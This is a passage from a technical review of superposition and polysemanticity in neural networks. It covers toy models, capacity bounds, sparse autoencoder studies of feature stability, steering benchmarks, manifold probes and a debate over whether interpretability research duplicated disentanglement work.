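The first model only stores and recovers features, whereas the layers of real networks also compute new features from old ones. It also has no privileged basis, because rotating its hidden layer doesn't change its output, so it can't show when single neurons become polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a network with a ReLU on its hidden layer to output the absolute value of each feature, with features now ranging from −1 to 1. This takes two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

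With 100 features and 40 neurons, a network without superposition could handle 20 features. When every feature was always active, each neuron responded to a single feature. When features were active 10% of the time, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 1%, some neurons responded to one feature and others were highly polysemantic, as in InceptionV1, and the neurons for the most important features tended to respond only to those features. At 0.1%, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic.

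In one of these networks, two features, a and b, share a neuron in a way that protects a at the expense of b. The neuron's input weights are 2 for a and −½ for b, and its output weights are ½ and 2. If b = −1, the neuron outputs 0.5, which gives the right answer for b and adds an error of only 0.25 to a. If a = 1, the neuron outputs 2, which gives the right answer for a but adds 4 to b. A second neuron strongly inhibits the output for b whenever a is active, turning the large positive error into a negative one that the final ReLU mostly removes.

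Computing in superposition is harder than storing information in it, however. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute many simple yes-or-no functions. A layer can store d answers in only about log d dimensions, but under Adler and Shavit's assumptions, a network with m neurons per layer can compute at most about m²/log m of them.

### How many features fit

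Olah explains the limits on storage by counting patterns. A layer with m bits has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in every combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so the layer can hold at most m such features. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, the layer can hold 2ᵐ features, although reading them takes a nonlinear function. Composition and superposition compete because a pattern the layer reserves for a combination of features can't be used for an extra feature.

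Sparse features are the exception because most combinations never occur. Recording which of a thousand features are active takes 1,000 bits if any combination can occur. If at most five are active at once, there are about 8.3 trillion combinations, and 43 bits are enough to tell them apart.

Counting alone does not show that anyone could decode such a compact code. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, deals with that question. It asks when one can recover a list of n numbers from m weighted sums, with m smaller than n, if at most k of the numbers are non-zero. One standard method considers all the lists that would produce the observed sums and picks the one with the smallest total of absolute values. Among the codes for the point (1.2, 1.6) in the dictionary learning example, 2c has a total of 2 and 1.2a + 1.6b has a total of 2.8, so the method finds the sparse one. In many settings,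 recovery is possible only if m is at least proportional to

k · log(n/k)

For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 1988, Rosenfeld and Touretzky derived a capacity formula of nearly the same form for coarse-coded symbols, with the number of units proportional to k times the logarithm of the number of symbols.

In the toy model k isn't fixed, because each feature is active with probability p, so about pn of the n features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues substitute this into the bound and get m proportional to n · p · log(1/p). The number of features then grows only linearly with the number of dimensions, at a rate that depends on sparsity. Ignoring the unknown constant, the limit is about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001.

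A neural network usually falls short of what compressed sensing achieves, because compressed sensing solves an optimisation problem for each input, while a layer computes only a weighted sum and a simple nonlinear function. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can read every combination of k active features needs a width nearly proportional to k², instead of k. With ten times as many active features, it needs roughly 100 times the width.

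### Old ingredients and new evidence

Most of the ingredients were old, from Hinton's sparsity condition to Arora's sparse sums of directions.

The first new element was that Elhage and colleagues had both a list of the true features and a trained network that had been free to ignore the extra ones. They could therefore say that sparse features in superposition were the "ground truth" of the model, not just a convenient way of describing it. Hinton had chosen the overlapping patterns in his word-set calculation himself, and Arora had no list of true features to compare the learned directions with.

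The toy models also showed that changing only the sparsity of the data could turn superposition on or off, and the loss formula explains why. This answers a question that Goh and Yun had left open, at least for toy models. The sharp boundary between having and not having superposition was the least expected result. It offers some hope to anyone who wants to train networks without superposition, because superposition may disappear completely under some conditions.

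Teams at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the results before publication. Redwood also found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so the boundaries in the published diagrams do not generalize.

The main weakness is the data, which the researchers generated by assuming that the true features are numerous, sparse and mostly independent. They also measured success by reconstruction alone. For real networks, they offered only observations that fit the theory. In InceptionV1, for example, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are more specific and presumably rarer.

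### When features occur together

Elhage and colleagues also tested features with simple correlations. The model gave features that always occurred together perpendicular directions if there was room, and neighbouring ones if there wasn't. When space was tighter still, it merged them into one feature. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. The last result fits the explanation for the car neurons, since dogs and cars seldom appear in the same place in an image.

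Real features have much richer correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on passages from Wikipedia. Each feature represented one of 10,000 common words, with the value 1 if the word appeared in the passage and 0 if not, so the true features were still known.

They found that interference can help. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the direction for "Christmas" lay close to that of "December", so a passage containing "December" already raised the readout for "Christmas". The effect was clearest for words connected with the Beatles. When the input contained only one such word, the model barely reconstructed it. In real passages, the model explained more than half of the variance, and the surrounding words improved the result for 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When those words appeared without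 "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

The 12 months formed a circle because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. No month was perpendicular to the others, yet a linear readout recovered them, explaining 98% of the variance. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. In a model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout.

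Small layers and weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, both favour helpful interference. Filtering out interference requires a direction of about length 1 for every feature, so the squared weights add up to about the number of features, whereas using the correlations between features requires squared weights that add up to only about the number of dimensions.

It is debatable whether linear superposition is the same phenomenon that the 2022 toy models demonstrated. If a few hundred underlying topics explain most of the variation in 10,000 words, one could count the topics as the features, and there would be enough dimensions for all of them. Under Olah's distinction, that part of the code looks more like composition than superposition.

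### Superposition in larger models

Language models hold many more features than toy models, but nobody has a list of them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used the vocabulary instead. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with at most a few thousand dimensions.

They first trained toy models with varied feature frequencies, using weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred. With strong superposition, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m across a wide range of frequencies, because the squared overlap between directions also falls as 1/m.

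They then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The tokens' output directions overlapped by roughly the predicted amount. The part of the loss that depends on the width m fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1.

The overlap result is weaker than it looks, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. It shows that the token directions are well spread out, but not that training arranged them carefully. The fit to the loss is more informative, although Liu and colleagues mention another theory that predicts the same relationship from the averaging of noisy parameters. They argue that this other theory applies mainly to models with more parameters than they need. Their own calculation also leaves out the layers between the input and the output, where most interpretability researchers look for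 features.

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which send each input to only some of their parts. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that such models would have less superposition, because unused neurons require no computation. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, confirmed this in toy models with the same total number of parameters. The more experts a model had, the fewer features it stored per dimension. They reproduced the phase change in ordinary models, but its sharp boundaries disappeared when there were several experts. The ordinary models reconstructed their inputs better, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

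Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that interference between unrelated features in full-size language models isn't random and that its patterns carry over from one model to another.

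## Sparse autoencoders judged by the older fields' tests

Elhage and colleagues could check their toy models against known features, which nobody can do for a language model. But if a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a much larger set, dictionary learning should be able to find those directions. Since 2023 researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders for this, and the results have met much the same objections as β-VAEs and concept vectors did.

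### The architecture

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer, which is much wider than the activation vector x that it takes as input. Each hidden unit stands for one learned feature. (Many papers call these units latents, to keep them apart from the features of the data.) The encoder computes each unit's activation from x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each activation by a direction dᵢ and adds up the results, together with a fixed vector m:

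x′ = m + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

In the version that *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes, training minimises the average of

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + ...)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Without the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty, training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

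The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate every feature's value. If x consists of one feature with value v along a direction of length 1, the loss is (v − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = v − λ/2. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations. Two other common designs are BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each one, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature.

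A single pass through an encoder is weaker than k-SVD, which searches for the best directions for each vector. Suppose again that the directions are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), and that only one of them is ever active, with a value of at most 1. The encoder weights (1, −0.75) recover the value of a exactly, because their dot product with c is zero and with b is negative. No weights do the same for c, because c = 0.6a + 0.8b, so any weights that give zero or less for both a and b also give zero or less for c. The encoder therefore needs a negative bias. Weights of (3, 4) with a bias of −4 give the correct value for c when it is 1, but give zero when it is 0.8 or less.

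The encoder weights that read a feature point in a different direction from the feature itself. In Pahde and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns, the encoder is the filter. Researchers usually treat the decoder's direction as the feature.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could extract features with a single clear meaning from a one-layer transformer. They also noticed that features can split in a larger dictionary. A feature for base64 text became three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

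*Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic released in May 2024, applied sparse autoencoders to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million working features in the largest dictionary.

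One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as text, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to code errors, sarcasm or deception, and changing a feature's activation changed the model's output in line with the feature's apparent meaning. The researchers caution that a feature for lying doesn't mean that the model lies. They chose their first examples for being easy to interpret. They also acknowledge that the set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to test whether it captures the model's computations.

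Interpretable features are weaker evidence than they seem that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Heap and others in which the features of autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also received plausible automatic explanations. Researchers who interpreted neurons by the inputs that activated them most had earlier faced the same problem, because random directions also looked interpretable.

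### Two runs on the same data

Locatello and colleagues had found that disentanglement scores depended on the random seed about as much as on the method. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoders also depend on the seed. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights.

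Since the order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they must be paired before they can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7. That threshold is fairly generous, since it allows an angle of 45 degrees, but only 42% of the features passed. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% passed.

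Even across nine sparse autoencoder training runs, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, so any single run probably misses features worth knowing about. The overlap between runs was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training.

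Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones. This is hard to reconcile with Song and colleagues' experiment on artificial data, where TopK came much closer to the true directions. The difference may be because each artificial input had three active features, which suits a method that keeps a fixed number, while the number probably varies in real activations.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on a middle layer of GPT-2 and checked, for each feature of one run, how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction whose cosine with it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the model, dictionary size and matching rule differ. Many features reappeared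 in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

Removing unstable features did far less damage than removing stable ones, both to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features being active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of them and 11% of the stable features.

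However, the unstable features spanned a similar subspace in each run, so they were not pure noise. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder often finds the same region of the space but learns different axes within it. This is the rotation problem of β-VAE, confined to a part of the space where sparsity doesn't single out one set of axes. They also built a dictionary from features that recurred across runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary one.

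The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's. But in one autoencoder design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Two full-size runs with different seeds would not match completely either, so 100% is the wrong baseline for these figures. Still, judging by reconstruction alone would have meant stopping training long before the features settled.

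### Dictionaries of different sizes

Tests of agreement between seeds compare dictionaries of the same size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size is the right one. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete, and if its features are atomic, meaning that none breaks down into simpler ones.

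A method called stitching tests completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice. For two dictionaries trained on GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 features, the outcome depended mostly on whether the added feature had a cosine above 0.7 with an existing one. In the larger dictionary, 657 features fell below this threshold. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.48 higher than the larger one's when this feature was inactive and 0.77 higher when it was active.

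To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It described 49,152 directions with 2,304 more basic ones, using about four for each. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

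Their explanation uses almost the same example as Thorpe's. Given three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can store six features and describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A larger one has room for all nine combinations, and using them lowers the sparsity penalty. If blue and square have perpendicular directions of length 1, a blue square with both at value 1 has a penalty of 2. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. Making the dictionary larger can therefore turn a compositional code back into a local one.

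The Einstein result is not conclusive. The meta-SAE's breakdown explained only 55% of the variance of the feature directions. A language model might also have a genuine Einstein feature that lies near "scientist" because the two occur together, as "Christmas" lay near "December" in Prieto and colleagues' models.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that atomic features exist. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from some dictionary, and that the data contain every combination of K features in sufficient variety. Under these assumptions, they prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the same vectors exactly must sometimes use at least 2K features for one vector. Similarly, a language with a single word for "tree beside a pavement" but no separate words for the tree and the pavement would have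 to describe a lone tree with that word plus another meaning "without the pavement".

A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. With suitable sparsity, such a dictionary should recover the most common features first, and more of them as it grows. If the frequencies of features fall with the square of their rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size.

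The measured overlap between dictionaries was better than the guarantee. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For one model, 73% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries, and for the other model, 69% did. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the share was at most 15% and typically about 1%, so similar data alone don't explain the overlap.

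They also found that small dictionaries had merged some features. One feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest dictionary had separate features for these. So a dictionary can merge things that belong apart when it is too small, as with these unrelated things that share a word, or when it is too large for its sparsity setting.

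Splitting may result partly from the limit on how many features can be active per text. As Peng and colleagues' dictionaries grew, the feature for words beginning with "a" first got worse, because more specific features took over, and then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features per text as the largest ones.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Common features seem to persist across sizes, and Leask and colleagues also found many features with close counterparts in other dictionaries. It is unclear whether the rest would become stable with more features and better settings. Peng and colleagues' results come from embedding models and vary the size and the data, so they provide no evidence about the dependence on seeds.

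### One concept, many features

Disentanglement researchers had tested their codes on data with known factors. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, did the same for sparse autoencoders. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also control how strongly two concepts were correlated, such as positive sentiment and science. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

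One test was an extended version of the DCI score, which measures completeness (whether each concept depends on only one feature) as well as disentanglement. The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement because most features tracked a single concept, but low on completeness because each concept was spread over many features. A classifier for a concept generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving.

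A related problem is absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The sparsity penalty is lower if the "lion" feature's direction also encodes the first letter, because then only one feature has to be active. The general feature then stays off for "lion", and someone who reads it as a detector for words starting with L will find unexplained gaps.

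Mueller and colleagues also looked for the single feature that correlates best with each concept. Linear classifiers trained on labels were substantially better than any autoencoder until two concepts had a correlation of about 0.9 in the training data. The design most robust to correlation learns from the differences between paired sentences in which some concepts change. Locatello, Poole and colleagues had used pairs of images in a similar way.

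In the most important test, Mueller and colleagues intervened on individual features. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they found the feature that correlated best with that value and set it to five times its maximum activation. They then used classifiers on the last layer to measure how far every concept had moved. The selectivity score is the intended effect divided by the sum of the effects on all unrelated values. With weakly correlated concepts, the mean score in Pythia-70M was 0.84 for TopK autoencoders and 0.29 for ordinary ones, and in Gemma-2-2B it was 0.45 and 0.25. On average, the side effects together were therefore larger than the intended effect, although each one could still be smaller. A few features were much more selective than the average.

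These side effects came from individual features, each of which moved several concepts by itself, and not from interactions between features. When the researchers changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes. A feature can therefore respond to only one concept and still affect others when someone changes it. Concept activation vectors had the same gap between reading and intervening. The experiment covers only four concepts in artificial sentences, so it does not show how common the problem is among the millions of features in a large dictionary.

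### Comparison with labelled examples

Researchers who can name the concept they want could skip the dictionary and find a direction from labelled examples. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the automatic descriptions of existing sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote training texts, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples.

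In the detection test, each method had to recognise new texts that contained the concept. The negative examples included texts that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the method changed the model's activations while the model answered an ordinary instruction. Another language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 separately for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall.

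| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns detection and steering together) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching automatic description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

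The two rows for autoencoders show that the dictionary usually contained a feature that detected the concept fairly well, but it often wasn't the feature whose description named the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that the quality of these descriptions partly explains the poor result. Even when labels were used to choose the feature, though, the autoencoder only matched word counting, which also suggests that detection was fairly easy in this test.

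Methods that detected concepts well again did not always steer well. The linear classifier was among the best detectors but among the worst at steering, and choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept made steering slightly worse. The difference between averages steered better than the classifier, as expected from Pahde and colleagues' analysis of concept vectors.

In March 2025, two months after *AxBench* appeared, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Others kept using them and argued that the benchmark had been unfair. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the features' automatic descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, discarded features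 that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs, and chose a steering strength for each pair.

Features chosen this way came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of additional weights and had scored 0.615 in *AxBench*, but they remained behind prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting an unfair comparison because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. Their result is good evidence that some autoencoder features steer well, but weaker evidence that a dictionary will contain a good feature for any particular concept, because the procedure keeps the concepts that the dictionary represents best. The procedure also needs labels, and the main attraction of sparse autoencoders was that they did not need any.

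The benchmark suits methods that start from a list of concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of studying a network. Concept-based interpretability starts with a concept and looks for the part of the network that represents it, while reverse engineering starts with the parts and tries to work out what they do. The paper mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition by using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this only after studying the network, and nobody would have put it on a list of concepts to test.

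Methods that use labels have so far outperformed sparse autoencoders whenever the concept was known in advance, and Mueller and colleagues recommend such methods for that case. Sparse autoencoders are still a reasonable choice for finding unexpected features, but this use is much harder to benchmark because a test requires already knowing which features should be found.

### Features that are curves

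All of these methods assume that a feature is a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and others (2024) in which a group of autoencoder features for the days of the week formed a circle in GPT-2. A circle needs two dimensions, and neither means much without the other.

An autoencoder can still reconstruct a circle, but in more than one way. Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1. Four directions, in two opposite pairs at right angles, reconstruct every day with at most two of them active at a time, and the average sparsity penalty is about 1.27λ. Rotating all four together by any angle reconstructs the days equally well, at almost exactly the same penalty. If the dictionary has enough spare features, it can instead give each day its own direction, which reduces the penalty to λ. The same circle in the same language model can therefore produce different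 features with different seeds, and split into more features in a larger dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and others (2026) that makes a similar argument about seeds.

Many quantities are continuous, such as time, place and colour, and a language model may store them along curved lines or surfaces, which researchers call representation manifolds. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, developed a method for finding them. He assumes that an activation vector is the sum of a point φ(z) on the manifold, where z might be a year, and a remainder that depends on everything else in the input. (This is superposition in Smolensky's sense.)

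An ordinary linear probe looks for weights w that predict the year itself. Modell's probe also learns which functions of the year the activations can predict:

1. Find the smooth function f₁(z), the weights w and the constant b for which w·x + b predicts f₁(z) with the smallest squared error. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f₁ = 0 would be a perfect but useless answer.
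2. Repeat this for further functions f₂, f₃ and so on, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. For each function, use linear regression to find the direction uₖ in which the activations change when fₖ changes.
4. Combine the results into the manifold, φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + ...

For the days on a circle, the functions would be the sine and cosine of the day's angle. Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. Both produced manifolds that bend through several dimensions. The model represented some functions of the date or location more precisely than the date or location itself. A linear readout of the activations could roughly separate the decades and many of the states.

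He then added vectors that follow the time curve to the model's activations, and this changed the release year the model gave for a work. The model therefore appears to use the curve. A dictionary of separate directions could only approximate such a curve in pieces, perhaps with one feature per decade, and a larger dictionary could always divide it more finely. At least for continuous quantities, this splitting would then have no natural stopping point at which the features were atomic in the sense of Peng and colleagues.

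Modell's probe needs the date or the coordinates of every example, so it can only find manifolds for quantities someone has thought to measure. He mentions only one earlier proposal for isolating multidimensional features, by Engels and others, who cluster the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

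## What the cases share, where they differ, and the charge of duplication

Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about what a feature is, where it is located in a network and how many features a network can hold. The table compares the nine cases in roughly historical order.

| Case | What counts as a feature | Where researchers look | Features compared with dimensions | Labels or assumptions | The network |
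|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse coding and word sets | an item, such as a dot at a position or a word | patterns over shared units | more, if few are present at once | the designer knows the items | mostly designed by hand |
| Family trees and word vectors | a division of people into groups; a relationship between words | single units; directions | no more than dimensions | labelled word pairs, or inspection of a few units | existing |
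| Word senses | a topic in which a word occurs | directions | about seven times as many | at most five topics per word | existing |
| β-VAE | a factor of variation | single dimensions of the code | no more than dimensions | independent factors | trained to be legible |
| Impossibility theorem | an independent factor | single dimensions of the code | equal | proves that independence is not enough | trained to be legible, in the experiments |
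| Network Dissection and Net2Vec | a concept on a fixed list | single filters; combinations of filters | no assumption | labelled images | existing |
| Concept vectors, ACE and CRAFT | a concept with examples; a cluster of image pieces | directions | a few per class | examples, or limits on the factorisation | existing |
| Toy models | a variable that the researchers made up | directions | more, if features are sparse | the researchers know the features | new, but not trained to be legible |
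| Sparse autoencoders | a direction that few inputs activate | the decoder's directions | many times more | sparsity | existing |

Four of the cases allow more features than dimensions, and all four depend on sparsity: coarse coding, word senses, toy models and sparse autoencoders. Only the disentanglement researchers, in the rows on β-VAE and the theorem, tried to train networks that people could read directly. Disentanglement and superposition research therefore differ in two columns of the table. But both try to recover features from unlabelled data by making an assumption, which led to the complaint that superposition research had repeated the older field's work.

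### Casper's charge

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, argued in a series of forum posts that interpretability researchers in AI safety had isolated themselves from the rest of machine learning. One of his main examples was their work on polysemanticity and superposition. Bengio and his coauthors had called for disentangled representations in 2012, and a large literature followed. Casper thought the two groups were working on the same problem under different names. In a comment posted as scasper, he wrote that the AI-safety community's work on these topics "has created generational confusion and insularity that are harmful", and said that the terminology had confused and limited him. A newcomer who learns the term "superposition" has little reason to search for "entanglement", and may spend time reinventing existing methods.

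His most concrete example was the softmax linear unit, an activation function that Anthropic researchers proposed in 2022. It makes the neurons in a layer compete to be active, which reduces polysemanticity. On Daniel Filan's podcast, Casper described it as a form of lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress others, and said disentanglement researchers already knew this was useful. It was roughly the only method he knew of from the AI-safety side for reducing polysemanticity directly, while the older literature had several.

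He was milder in the interview than in his posts. He said that new names aren't bad in themselves, and that two formalisms can lead to richer results than one. His example was the theory of computation, where Turing machines and the lambda calculus reached the same result in different ways.

### The replies

Filan objected that one of the original papers on superposition discusses disentanglement, and that the paper on softmax linear units uses the term "lateral inhibition". Casper agreed that the authors probably knew the earlier work. He was concerned instead about the wider community, which tends to read papers from a few laboratories. When Filan asked which outside work deserved more attention, Casper suggested methods for generating inputs that expose a network's faults. He didn't name a disentanglement result that superposition researchers had missed, which makes the charge harder to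 assess.

Several readers of the posts agreed with Casper, and one had seen the same insularity in AI-safety work on learning human values. Among those who disagreed, one thought it was normal for two groups to study an idea under different names and useful to have both perspectives. This reader said that to show real duplication, Casper would need an older paper on entanglement that made the same points as Anthropic's, with similar experiments. Another argued that restating known ideas is productive because nobody works out all the consequences of what they know. Casper accepted that restating ideas can be productive but didn't think it had been in this case.

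*Toy Models of Superposition* came out in September 2022, before the posts, and Casper acknowledged that it covered earlier work much more thoroughly than the 2017 and 2020 articles on polysemantic neurons. In it, Elhage and colleagues say that disentanglement tries to impose a privileged basis, while neurons usually have one already and many respond cleanly to one feature. They therefore treat a polysemantic neuron as an anomaly and ask how to remove the superposition that may cause it. They add that ideas from disentanglement might help in designing networks that resist superposition.

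This contrast fits image classifiers better than language models. According to the same paper, clean neurons seem rare in large language models, and later measurements found that the axes of the residual stream are only slightly better than random ones. Sparse autoencoders often take their inputs from the residual stream, so their users, much like someone looking at a VAE's code, start with axes that mean little.

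Olah responded to the general worry about missed work in an informal note of May 2023. He wrote that cross-disciplinary research always risks overlooking something important, made no claim of novelty, and asked readers to send him references on the difference between composition and superposition. He had the neuroscience and connectionism literatures in mind and didn't mention disentanglement, so he left Casper's specific point unanswered.

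### Entangled codes and codes in superposition

Much of the disagreement depends on definitions. In the interview with Filan, Casper used "entanglement" for any case in which neurons and concepts don't match one to one, whatever the reason. Ten features can't match five neurons one to one, so every layer in superposition is entangled in his sense. But an entangled layer need not be in superposition, because its features may be perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons. Rotating the layer's activations can then give each feature its own neuron, which is impossible for ten features in five dimensions.

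"Entanglement" is a reasonable synonym for polysemanticity but not for superposition. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction, and add that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. A researcher who treated all polysemanticity as superposition would make the opposite mistake to Casper's.

β-VAE was designed for data with a few factors, all present in every image, whereas superposition research studies what a network does when it has fewer dimensions than features and most features are usually absent.

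Carrying a result across this divide can mislead, as an example from neuroscience shows. Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables, which sounds like polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Orhan and Ma, who found that mixing can make it harder to recover the separate stimuli from a population of neurons. In their numerical comparisons, it did more damage than halving the strength of the neurons' responses. This result and the finding that toy models benefit from sharing neurons can both be right, because in Orhan and Ma's analysis every variable has a value on every trial, and the decoders they consider don't include the ReLU with a negative bias that filters out interference in the toy models.

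### Where the repetition is closest

The closest precedents come from dictionary learning rather than disentanglement. Arora and colleagues modelled word vectors as sparse sums of more directions than dimensions and called this superposition. Yun and colleagues then applied dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021, two years before Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers had used sparse autoencoders to make word vectors readable before applying them to the activations of large language models. *Methodological disaster zone*, an undated rap verse on a Stanford web page that mocks work on sparse autoencoders, mentions SPINE, one of these methods for word vectors, and names k-SVD and independent component analysis as close relatives.

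Sparse coding and superposition research share the same problem, the same mathematics and some vocabulary. Superposition researchers also credited this earlier work more than any other. Elhage and colleagues named Arora's work as the earliest reference they knew, and called sparse coding probably the most natural mathematical way to "solve superposition". They also noted that neuroscientists usually think of neurons as a sparse code for their inputs, whereas interpretability researchers look for a sparse code hidden behind dense neurons. Their toy models combined known features with a trained network that was free to ignore some of them, which no earlier work had done.

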